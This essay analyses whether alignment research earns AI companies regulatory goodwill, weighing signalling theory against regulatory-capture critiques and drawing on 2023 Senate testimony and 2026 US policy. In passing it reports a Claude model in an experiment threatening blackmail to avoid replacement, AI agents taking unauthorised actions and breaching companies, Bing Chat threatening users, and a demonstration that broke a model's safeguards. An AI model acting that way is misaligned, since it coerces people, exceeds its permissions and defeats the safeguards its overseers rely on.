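# Alignment research as a source of regulatory goodwill and policy access for AI companies

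## The claim, and the institutions it concerns

Companies that build advanced AI systems also publish research on how to make those systems safe. Legislators and officials, who often know less about the technology than the companies do, ask them for advice and for early access to new models. On one view, being consulted in this way gives a company a business reason to keep funding alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. On the opposing view, the goodwill companies gain from this research mostly leads to rules that are weaker or favor the companies. The disagreement matters because AI companies largely decide for themselves how much alignment research to fund.

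In early April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials beforehand, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests new models, and had offered to help the government evaluate this one. Anthropic also wrote in the model's system card, a technical report published with it, that it had given the model to outside testers, including unnamed "government organizations". About three weeks after the announcement, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order about vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces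 Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that one option was a working group of executives and officials to design the oversight.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump called off the signing of that draft after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI czar. The lobbying firm BGR noted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the final text imposed no new mandatory regulations, and called the order a workable starting point.

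The evidence is too thin to read this as a trade of early access to a model for a say in the rules. A source told Axios that a testing framework was in the works before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI got the same briefing as Anthropic. Sacks reportedly dismissed the May draft as something "doomers" wanted, so a reputation for safety research was hardly what won him a hearing.

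### Four links, and a rival ending

The claim that safety research earns its keep through politics is a chain of four links:

1. A company does safety research.
2. Officials come to trust the company because of it.
3. Trust brings the company access to the people who write rules.
4. The access is worth enough that the company keeps funding the research.

People inside Anthropic have described parts of this chain, including the step from trust to access. Jack Clark, who led the company's policy team, wrote in 2023 that his staff tried to give policymakers impartial technical advice, including points that did not favour Anthropic. When he showed the company's model to the Congressional AI Caucus, he also broke its safeguards, getting it to go along with a question about making rabies airborne. He did this work partly because he expected that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would give more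 weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so. But Clark expected officials to reward candour and a willingness to take meetings, and a company can offer both with a small research programme.

Another remark, reproduced in Willison (2026), ties alignment research to officials more directly. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the company's blackmail experiment was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". In the experiment, Claude faced replacement at a fictional firm and threatened to expose an executive's affair. So at least one well-known alignment experiment was meant partly for officials. Clark and the unnamed researcher explained why the company talks to officials, but they didn't address the last link, which is whether the talking pays for the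 research.

The rival claim accepts much of the chain but holds that it ends with access producing favourable rules, and that the research budget is irrelevant. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that alignment techniques, evaluation frameworks, privacy tools and bias controls have an ulterior function as "mechanisms of legal influence". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a similar bargain in policy submissions, where companies ask for regulatory relief and offer voluntary cooperation.

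Both accounts can be true. A company might win lenient rules and keep funding alignment research, perhaps because the lenient rules make the access worth paying for. Cases are harder to judge when a rule suits both the company and the public. When California's governor had a working group draft a report on frontier AI, Anthropic replied that many of the recommendations matched what it already did under its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is a safety framework, meaning a published document that ties specified safeguards to specified model abilities. A law built on those recommendations would add little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of less careful rivals. A supporter of the four-link chain would call that a fair return on safety work, and a critic would call it an incumbent writing its own practices into law. Deciding between these views requires judging whether the rule is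 good, which can't be done from records of meetings.

A related argument, common among people who work on AI safety, holds that it is good to have safety-minded companies at the frontier because their access to regulators can lead to better rules. The four-link chain is about whether the research gets funded, and it could hold even if that access did the public no good.

### Which research officials want

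Safety research includes alignment research, but also tests for dangerous abilities, security work and safeguards against misuse. The Mythos Preview system card treats these separately. Some sections report tests of whether the model could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and another reports tests of whether it behaved as Anthropic intended. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but warned that the model's rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable.

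US officials have mostly asked for the first kind of work. The June order requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and use it to decide which models fall under the review. The voluntary framework that followed in August tests models' hacking powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, so what was at least partly an alignment failure led to tests of what models can do. CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs its evaluations of security risks towards "demonstrable risks". It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and does not include alignment among them.

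British officials seem to focus more on behaviour. In August 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's list of topics for outside testers of Mythos Preview also included loss of control, a topic close to alignment.

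If hacking tests and weapons screening are enough to earn officials' trust, a company can get the full political benefit while spending almost nothing on alignment. Every step in the argument could hold for safety research in general, and the claim would still fail for alignment research, which is the part it is usually meant to defend.

### Goodwill, access, consultation and capture

Regulatory goodwill is officials' willingness to believe a company, consult it and give it the benefit of the doubt. Policy access is the chance to influence rules through hearings, drafting meetings, working groups or joint testing. The chain treats goodwill as the cause of access, but a company can have one without the other. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a clear sign of ill will. Yet the company briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May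 and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The agencies had to defend their networks against models like Mythos, and Anthropic knew the most about that model.

That suggests another explanation for access, that officials listen to whoever builds the most powerful systems. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* assumes that Anthropic's ability to "stay in the room" depends on keeping its models at the frontier, though it also credits the company's openness about safety research as a source of authority. When introducing its policy proposals, Anthropic cites its ["front-row seat"](#) to the technology.

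This is how Anthropic argues that officials should listen to it, and the argument depends more on what the company knows than on what officials think of its character.

Consulting industry is a normal part of making rules. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has announced, for instance, that it is taking comments from anyone until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Other channels are open to fewer people. The White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear an overview of its testing framework, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders had little to comment on.

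Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who says capture can mean any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would cover almost every successful comment letter. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. This count is good evidence that industry influence is widespread, but weaker evidence of how often that influence made a rule worse.

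*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes industry participation from capture, describing participation as an important part of policymaking that can also cause capture. Of the 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper, nine named the management of information as a channel of industry influence and seven named status. Safety research would give a company influence through both channels, since it provides facts that officials lack and a reputation for seriousness. Industry figures plainly influenced the shortened review window in the June order. Whether that was capture depends on whether 90 days would have served the public better. Trump, who had said he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China, would answer that differently from Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

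### The bodies and the companies

The US Congress holds hearings, sets budgets and can pass federal laws that override state laws on the same subject, a power called preemption. State legislatures have written their own AI safety bills, sometimes against the wishes of federal officials. Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop such bills, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

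Two government testing institutes matter most. The UK AI Security Institute examines advanced models, often before release, but depends on companies to volunteer them. Its US counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI in June 2025 and by late October 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's,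 and in November it had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An office that small has to rely on the companies for models and technical help.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It also oversaw the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission, too, has had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic over Mythos on 1 June 2026.

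Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (the maker of Gemini) appear most often in the evidence. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI appear less often. Anthropic differs from the others because its founders set out to build frontier models so that a safety-focused company would be the first to encounter the most dangerous abilities. Much of the evidence on goodwill concerns Anthropic, and it may not apply to a company with a different history.

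### What kind of evidence bears on which link

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of signalling and capture | Whether each link, or the rival ending, is plausible | Cannot show what happened |
| Testimony, public comments and lobbying | Who gets access, and what they ask for | Seldom reveals why officials listened |
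| Testing agreements | Access, and which research officials value | Officials may want to test a dangerous model whatever they think of its maker |
| Drafting of the EU code | Whether access changed the rules | Many parties took part, so one company's effect is hard to trace |
| Bills, political spending and disputes | What companies sought, and whether goodwill survived conflict | Few cases, each with several causes |
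| Budgets, staffing and research choices | Whether access leads to more alignment research | Companies have other reasons to fund it |

The companies with the most capable models also tend to have the most money for safety research and the most dealings with governments, so research and access would go together even if neither caused the other. The most informative cases are therefore those where the two don't go together, such as a company that cuts its alignment work but keeps its meetings with officials, or one that does a great deal of alignment work but is refused meetings.

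## Theory: why safety research might earn trust, and why it might capture regulators

Any company can claim to care about safety, so for research to earn trust, officials need some reason to think that a careless company would not have done the same research. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how this can work, using the example of employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. If education is harder for unproductive workers, fewer of them will get degrees, and an employer can treat a degree as evidence of productivity even if the applicant learned nothing useful. Safety research might similarly be a costly signal, an action that shows what a company is like because a different kind of company would not find it worth copying.

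### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, officials cannot tell a careful AI company from a careless one, and they offer policy access to any company that does credible safety research. Access is worth $100 million to either company. The research costs the careful company $60 million, because it already employs the right people and has few embarrassing problems to find, but would cost the careless company $140 million. The careful company therefore gains $40 million by investing, while the careless one would lose $40 million, so officials can correctly infer that a company doing the research is careful.

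Officials can learn from the signal only when the value of access is between the two costs, here $60 million and $140 million. The table adds two cases in which the signal fails.

| What earns access | Value of access | Careful company's net gain | Careless company's net gain | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible research | $100 million | $40 million | −$40 million | Careful company only |
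| Credible research | $200 million | $140 million | $60 million | Both |
| A $10 million report | $100 million | $90 million | $90 million | Both |

Once access is worth $200 million, the careless company can pay for the research and still profit. If both companies invest, officials who began by giving each an even chance of being careful have no reason to change that estimate.

Officials also learn nothing if they settle for a $10 million report on a company's safety practices. This case is worse for the research, because even the careful company, which officials hoped to reward, no longer has a political reason to do it. The company earns $90 million from the report but only $40 million from doing the research.

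Companies can therefore do more research even when officials learn less from it. With access worth $200 million, the two companies together spend $200 million on research, compared with $60 million in the case where the signal works. Someone who cares only about research budgets should prefer the case in which officials learn nothing. That case may not last, because officials who notice that every company now does the research might stop giving access in return for it, and then neither company would have a political reason to continue.

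### Is the cost gap real?

The example depends on the gap between $60 million and $140 million, and nobody seems to have measured such a gap for AI companies. The gap may be small, because researchers' salaries and computing time cost a careless company about the same as a careful one, and a rich careless company may hardly notice the expense. Access may also be worth more to the careless company, because strict rules would hurt it more. If access is worth $160 million to the careless company and $100 million to the careful one, both invest, and regulators again can't use the investment to tell them apart.

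*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. It also describes a trade-off between signals that companies can send without changing their behaviour much and more demanding signals that may be incompatible with staying competitive. Once companies know which signal brings a reward, they may find ways to produce it without the corresponding behaviour.

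Research into a company's own failures is the most plausible source of a cost gap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers in their products, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents to sway a judge or jury. A company whose models often misbehave therefore has more to lose from publishing what it finds than one whose models rarely do, as Spence's theory requires. A paper on a general method for training models carries much less of this risk, so officials should learn less from it about the company that published it.

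A company that publishes some of its failures may still withhold others. Casper and his co-authors describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. To interpret a company's published failures correctly, officials would need some idea of what it left out.

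Research that improves products is a weaker signal. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation, compliance with regulation and usefulness among companies' reasons for doing safety work. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed this method as a safety technique, and it turned out to make AI systems more useful. Suppose the research in the invented example also brought either company $90 million in extra sales. The careless company's net cost would fall from $140 million to $50 million, and it too would invest to gain access worth $100 million. The alignment research with the best commercial prospects would then be the weakest evidence of a company's character, and companies would fund much of it even if no official ever read it.

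CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes room for this in its own account of costly signals. It defines them a little differently, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. Its four types are:

- tying hands, where a company makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which a company pays at the start, for example on testing facilities;
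- installment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing verification;
- reducible costs, which a company pays up front but can recover over time.

CSET puts investment in more interpretable AI models in the last group. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is a large part of alignment research. Investing in it isn't much of a sacrifice if the company earns the money back. A safety framework ties a company's hands only if somebody would punish the company for dropping it. Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it delayed releasing Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic lost time on the market that it couldn't recover, and the delay required no alignment research.

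Customers give companies another reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies AI technology to firms that build products on it. In the model, these firms sometimes want the provider to invest more in safety than it otherwise would, and as a group they would be willing to pay it to do so, but each would rather the others paid. If they solve this collective-action problem, safety investment rises without government involvement. Higher safety spending alone is therefore poor evidence that a company is trying to win regulators' goodwill.

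Officials also need signals less when they can check for themselves. A testing institute with access to a model can find out whether the model helps with hacking, regardless of what the company has published. It is much harder to test whether the company will handle its next model carefully, or whether a model behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Under signalling theory, alignment research is therefore most likely to earn trust on questions that officials can't yet test.

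### From Stigler to a two-part definition of capture

Signalling theory assumes that officials want to identify careful companies and serve the public. The economist George Stigler started instead from what companies want. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and get it designed and run mainly for their own benefit.

Stigler argued that an industry with political power may ask for limits on entry instead of cash because newcomers would rush in to share a subsidy. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Some of his examples involved rules with a respectable public purpose. In the early 1930s, US states limited the weight of trucks, which can damage roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000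 pounds if it served two or more. Damage to roads doesn't explain the difference, but trucks that ran between stations competed with the railways.

Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road condition is a public concern, so his own figures suggest that the limits reflected both private interests and the public interest, at least for the smaller trucks.

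Voters can end up putting up with rules that cost them money because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's work on how groups organise. AI seems to fit this well, since a handful of frontier developers face a public that mostly doesn't follow the details of model testing.

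The theory has well-known weaknesses. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first, citing Stigler's phrase "as a rule". Stigler's account also leaves room for outcomes that the largest firms would dislike. He wrote that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He also noted that official procedures are slow and costly and let powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs.

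Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now identify him with it. Wei and colleagues credit Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who edited the volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with the historian David Moss, and others with later extending the idea to industries that get too little regulation. Under their own definition, which draws partly on Carpenter's work, capture requires harm to the public interest caused by industry influence.

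A bad law that companies had nothing to do with is a policy failure but not capture, and a good law that companies lobbied for isn't capture either. Capture is therefore hard to prove, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees, for example, named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

The definition also implies that capture can occur even when the signal is reliable. Suppose officials correctly identify the careful company in the invented example, invite it to help write the rules and adopt most of what it suggests. They learned from the signal that the company was careful, but not whether its preferred rule was good for anyone else. The rule could be a bad one even though the company earned their trust honestly, and that trust may lead officials to examine its proposals less closely.

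### Influence through information

In discussions of AI policy, researchers worry more about information capture than about bribery or threats. Information capture is the influence that companies gain because regulators depend on them for technical information. Wei and colleagues divide it into agenda-setting, information management and information overload, citing the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on overload.

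Safety research can contribute to agenda-setting, information management and overload without anyone lying. A company sets the agenda when officials spend their time on the dangers its researchers chose to study. It manages information by deciding which results to publish. Companies can also overload an office that has few technical staff, which may be unable to check everything they send and may rely on their summaries instead. CAISI, with its small budget, looks especially vulnerable to overload.

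Honest research can also mislead because some harms are much easier to measure than others. Casper and his co-authors give the example of bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler associations remain and are harder to detect. A regulator who waits for measurements will tend to act on the harms that have been measured. Companies run many of the laboratories that produce these measurements, and in 2023 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

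Officials need not be gullible to depend on companies for information. Better information from companies often leads to better rules, and officials may reasonably prefer partial information to none. This dependence does harm when the information shifts a decision in the companies' favour and officials have no independent way to notice.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. A hypothetical rule with a fixed compliance cost of $20 million would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 20% from one with $100 million. The large company might well support the rule, and might sincerely think it wise.

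A safety rule that drives out small firms could still be good for the public, so evidence that it drove them out doesn't settle whether it was worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. US drug companies must show that new drugs are safe and effective, and large established firms can afford the cost far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

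The cost gap that could make safety research a good signal also gives a careful company a reason to want that research made compulsory. In the earlier example, the careful company has already spent $60 million on the research, so a law requiring it would cost that company almost nothing more but would cost its careless rival $140 million. Anthropic was in a similar position when California's working group recommended many practices that the company already followed. Such a law could favour the careful company and still be right if careless companies are dangerous.

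Economists sometimes explain such alliances with the story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison explains how sincere campaigners could help a company with other motives, but it doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong about the danger.

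How much this matters in AI depends on who the rivals are. A $20 million cost would be minor for a frontier developer, so it could do little to protect Anthropic from Google. It might matter much more to a start-up, unless the law exempts small companies or less capable models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that exemptions for less capable models may not last. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many more as the technology improves, eventually including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

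Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. Under his proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies and, in return, be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He lists alignment and control research among the safeguards that governance should encourage. His scheme would replace goodwill with a defined legal benefit. That would make the reward for safety work more predictable, but it would also give companies a strong interest in lenient overseers. Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

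Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, August 2025) makes a broader case for caution. According to the abstract, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, new technologies invite a form of capture in which powerful organisations use regulations to "unjustly enrich themselves", and AI safety has enormous potential for it. Metcalf describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Because the claim is about what could happen, it is a good reason to examine safety rules closely, but much weaker grounds for calling any particular rule captured.

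Weak rules may be a greater danger than strict ones, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought. One way to weaken a rule is to shift it from the developer of a general-purpose model to the businesses that adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this as a game. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the developer chooses how safe and how capable to make its technology, and a specialist firm then adapts it. Weak standards that apply only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment and can improve both safety and performance.

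*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is more favourable to rules on downstream products. In its model, these rules either increase safety investment or leave it unchanged, and the provider may also invest more. But the model assumes well-designed audits with large enough fines. Together, the two models give reason to be suspicious of a developer's request to regulate only downstream firms when the proposed standard is weak.

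### Safety techniques as mechanisms of influence

Yew and Judge bring capture theory closest to alignment research. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA used software design to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance from mechanisms of change. A company avoids a law by making violations harder to detect, or by switching to conduct that has the same effect but that the law doesn't cover. It changes a law to reduce the penalty for what it does, mostly through lobbying. Wu concentrated on software as a means of avoidance, and Yew and Judge add that technical work can also help change the law.

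Their examples of avoidance concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted records, which let them work out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought in a shop. Google argued that the encryption prevented both companies from seeing users' identifiable information. Because privacy laws usually apply to identifiable information, the encryption that protected users also supported an argument that the laws didn't cover the data.

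Evaluations and alignment techniques are both classed as mechanisms of change. The argument about evaluations starts with safety frameworks, whose promises are only as good as the tests that trigger them. Companies therefore stress that the tests are rigorous. Anthropic's framework describes evaluations as giving "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". Yet when the subject is regulation, companies also call the science of evaluation young, as OpenAI did in 2023 while urging governments to help it mature, and as Anthropic did in its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047. On this argument, the research that follows makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary frameworks more adequate, which makes it easier to justify delaying binding rules.

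A company that calls the tests both rigorous and young isn't necessarily being inconsistent. It might reasonably use an imperfect test to decide when to add safeguards, where a false alarm causes some delay, and still object to a law that imposes heavy penalties based on the same test. But if it cites its tests to assure the public that a model is safe to release, it needs to explain why a law couldn't require those tests, or at least require it to publish the results. Yew and Judge's point is strongest against companies that want to use the tests to reassure the public but oppose any legal obligation based on them.

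Developers describe some alignment techniques as needing little human involvement. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, AI systems supervise other AI systems, using written principles to identify harmful outputs. Yew and Judge argue that this description hides the human labour behind AI and makes human oversight look unnecessary. It could also blur legal responsibility, because it is harder to say who is at fault for a safety failure when a machine did the checking.

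Yew and Judge offer less evidence here. They cite documents from the European Parliament's archive unit which state that Constitutional AI "ensures" that the AI follows constitutional rules. Some officials evidently accepted this description, although the technique doesn't guarantee compliance. But the archive unit doesn't write AI law, and Yew and Judge do not identify a rule that legislators weakened because of that description. Their point about responsibility is also a prediction, since they describe no case in which a company escaped liability this way.

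Yew and Judge concede that safety technologies may work, and they don't claim that companies necessarily describe them falsely. But they argue that people who judge a technology only by its stated purpose may miss its effect on regulation.

That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't settle the question of motive. A technique can serve two purposes even if its developer intended only one. A company might study how models deceive people because deceptive models are dangerous or because customers won't buy them, and later mention the research to a legislator. Rosenstock makes a related point about signals, which can carry meanings their senders never intended. Showing that a company did research to gain influence would require evidence about its choices, such as moving money towards topics that legislators were asking about or cutting the work once a bill had failed.

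Yew and Judge could reply that motive hardly matters, because the public loses either way if a technique leads officials to drop a necessary rule. This is right about capture, but the claim that political returns fund alignment research does depend on motive. The critics' case also supports that claim, because if companies did this research largely to influence regulation, then the prospect of influence has been funding it. The two sides would still disagree about whether the research was worth the rules that came with it.

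### Calls for more evidence

Research can also give governments a reason to wait for more research before they regulate. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spread doubt about the harm they caused and insisted that governments needed more evidence before acting. They argue that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" can delay regulation in the same way, even when those calls are sincere.

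Casper and his co-authors mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Casper's team found its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to tell when anyone had met them. They also objected that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the affiliations.

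The wording Bommasani and his co-authors chose gives them a fair defence. Their high standard applies to highly committal policy, which leaves governments free to adopt lighter measures sooner. The article also called for a registry, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and his co-authors acknowledge this, but complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

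The remaining disagreement is about what governments should do while the evidence is poor. Casper and his co-authors separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to label nutrition content is a process rule. Weak evidence may justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

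Measures of this kind would give officials incident reports from every developer, so they would depend less on the one that chooses to be open. That would reduce both the opportunity for information capture and the value of openness as a signal. A company that already publishes its failures would lose part of its advantage over companies that hide theirs, but it would also have one less reason to stop, since its rivals would have to disclose their failures too.

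Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and his co-authors call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible, and answer complaints about the wider list by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the heavier measures, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies, but a smaller developer without a compliance department would have to build one. The measures could therefore raise rivals' costs too, unless the law set a sensible threshold for size or capability.

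## Studies of testimony, public comments and lobbying

Congressional hearings leave a public record of the research that companies mention to legislators, what the companies ask for and how the legislators react. In 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic at hearings ten weeks apart. Both described their companies' safety work and asked for regulation.

### Two chief executives before the Senate

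Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its latest model, before releasing it, and that this included tests for dangerous abilities and red-teaming by outsiders. He also said that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and to refuse harmful requests than any other widely used model of similar ability. He suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability.

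Altman cited no study in his opening statement, and OpenAI's research may have had little to do with why he was there. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, told him that the senators had wanted him because he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". Officials seldom explain so plainly why they give a company access. Blumenthal valued candour about risk, as Jack Clark had expected officials to. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT, which Blumenthal had just used to write part of his opening remarks, so it would have been odd to leave the company out of a hearing on AI.

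It is hard to credit Altman with persuading anyone. Before Altman spoke, Blumenthal had argued that the law should make AI companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. When Blumenthal later asked about having independent laboratories publish something like nutrition labels for AI models, Altman called it "a great idea".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, said that the big technology companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. He pointed out that OpenAI had once promised to work free of any need for financial return, and that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, which would make a company's own account of its testing much less important.

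One exchange suggests how easily officials can mistake a concern about alignment for a different problem, in which case they can't reward research on it. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and wondered whether he had meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered at some length about jobs. Marcus then observed that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was.

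Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified on 25 July. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) introduced him as the head of a company "known for being slow and careful to deploy the technology". So Anthropic's reputation came at least partly from holding products back.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) lists Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, red-teaming and interpretability, but dwells on a study of biological weapons. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months examining whether language models could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless someone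 put safeguards in place.

He described the study only in outline. He offered any senator a private briefing and said the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. Secrecy about weapons is sensible, but it meant the senators had to take the finding largely on trust. The research got Anthropic meetings with officials, who then depended on the company for facts they couldn't easily check.

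Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chips to the trained models on companies' servers, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund research on testing methods, led by NIST. He conceded that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and said that this might be necessary. A company trying to weaken regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic had promised the White House four days earlier to do this kind of testing, so a law would have been less of a burden to it than to rivals that had promised nothing.

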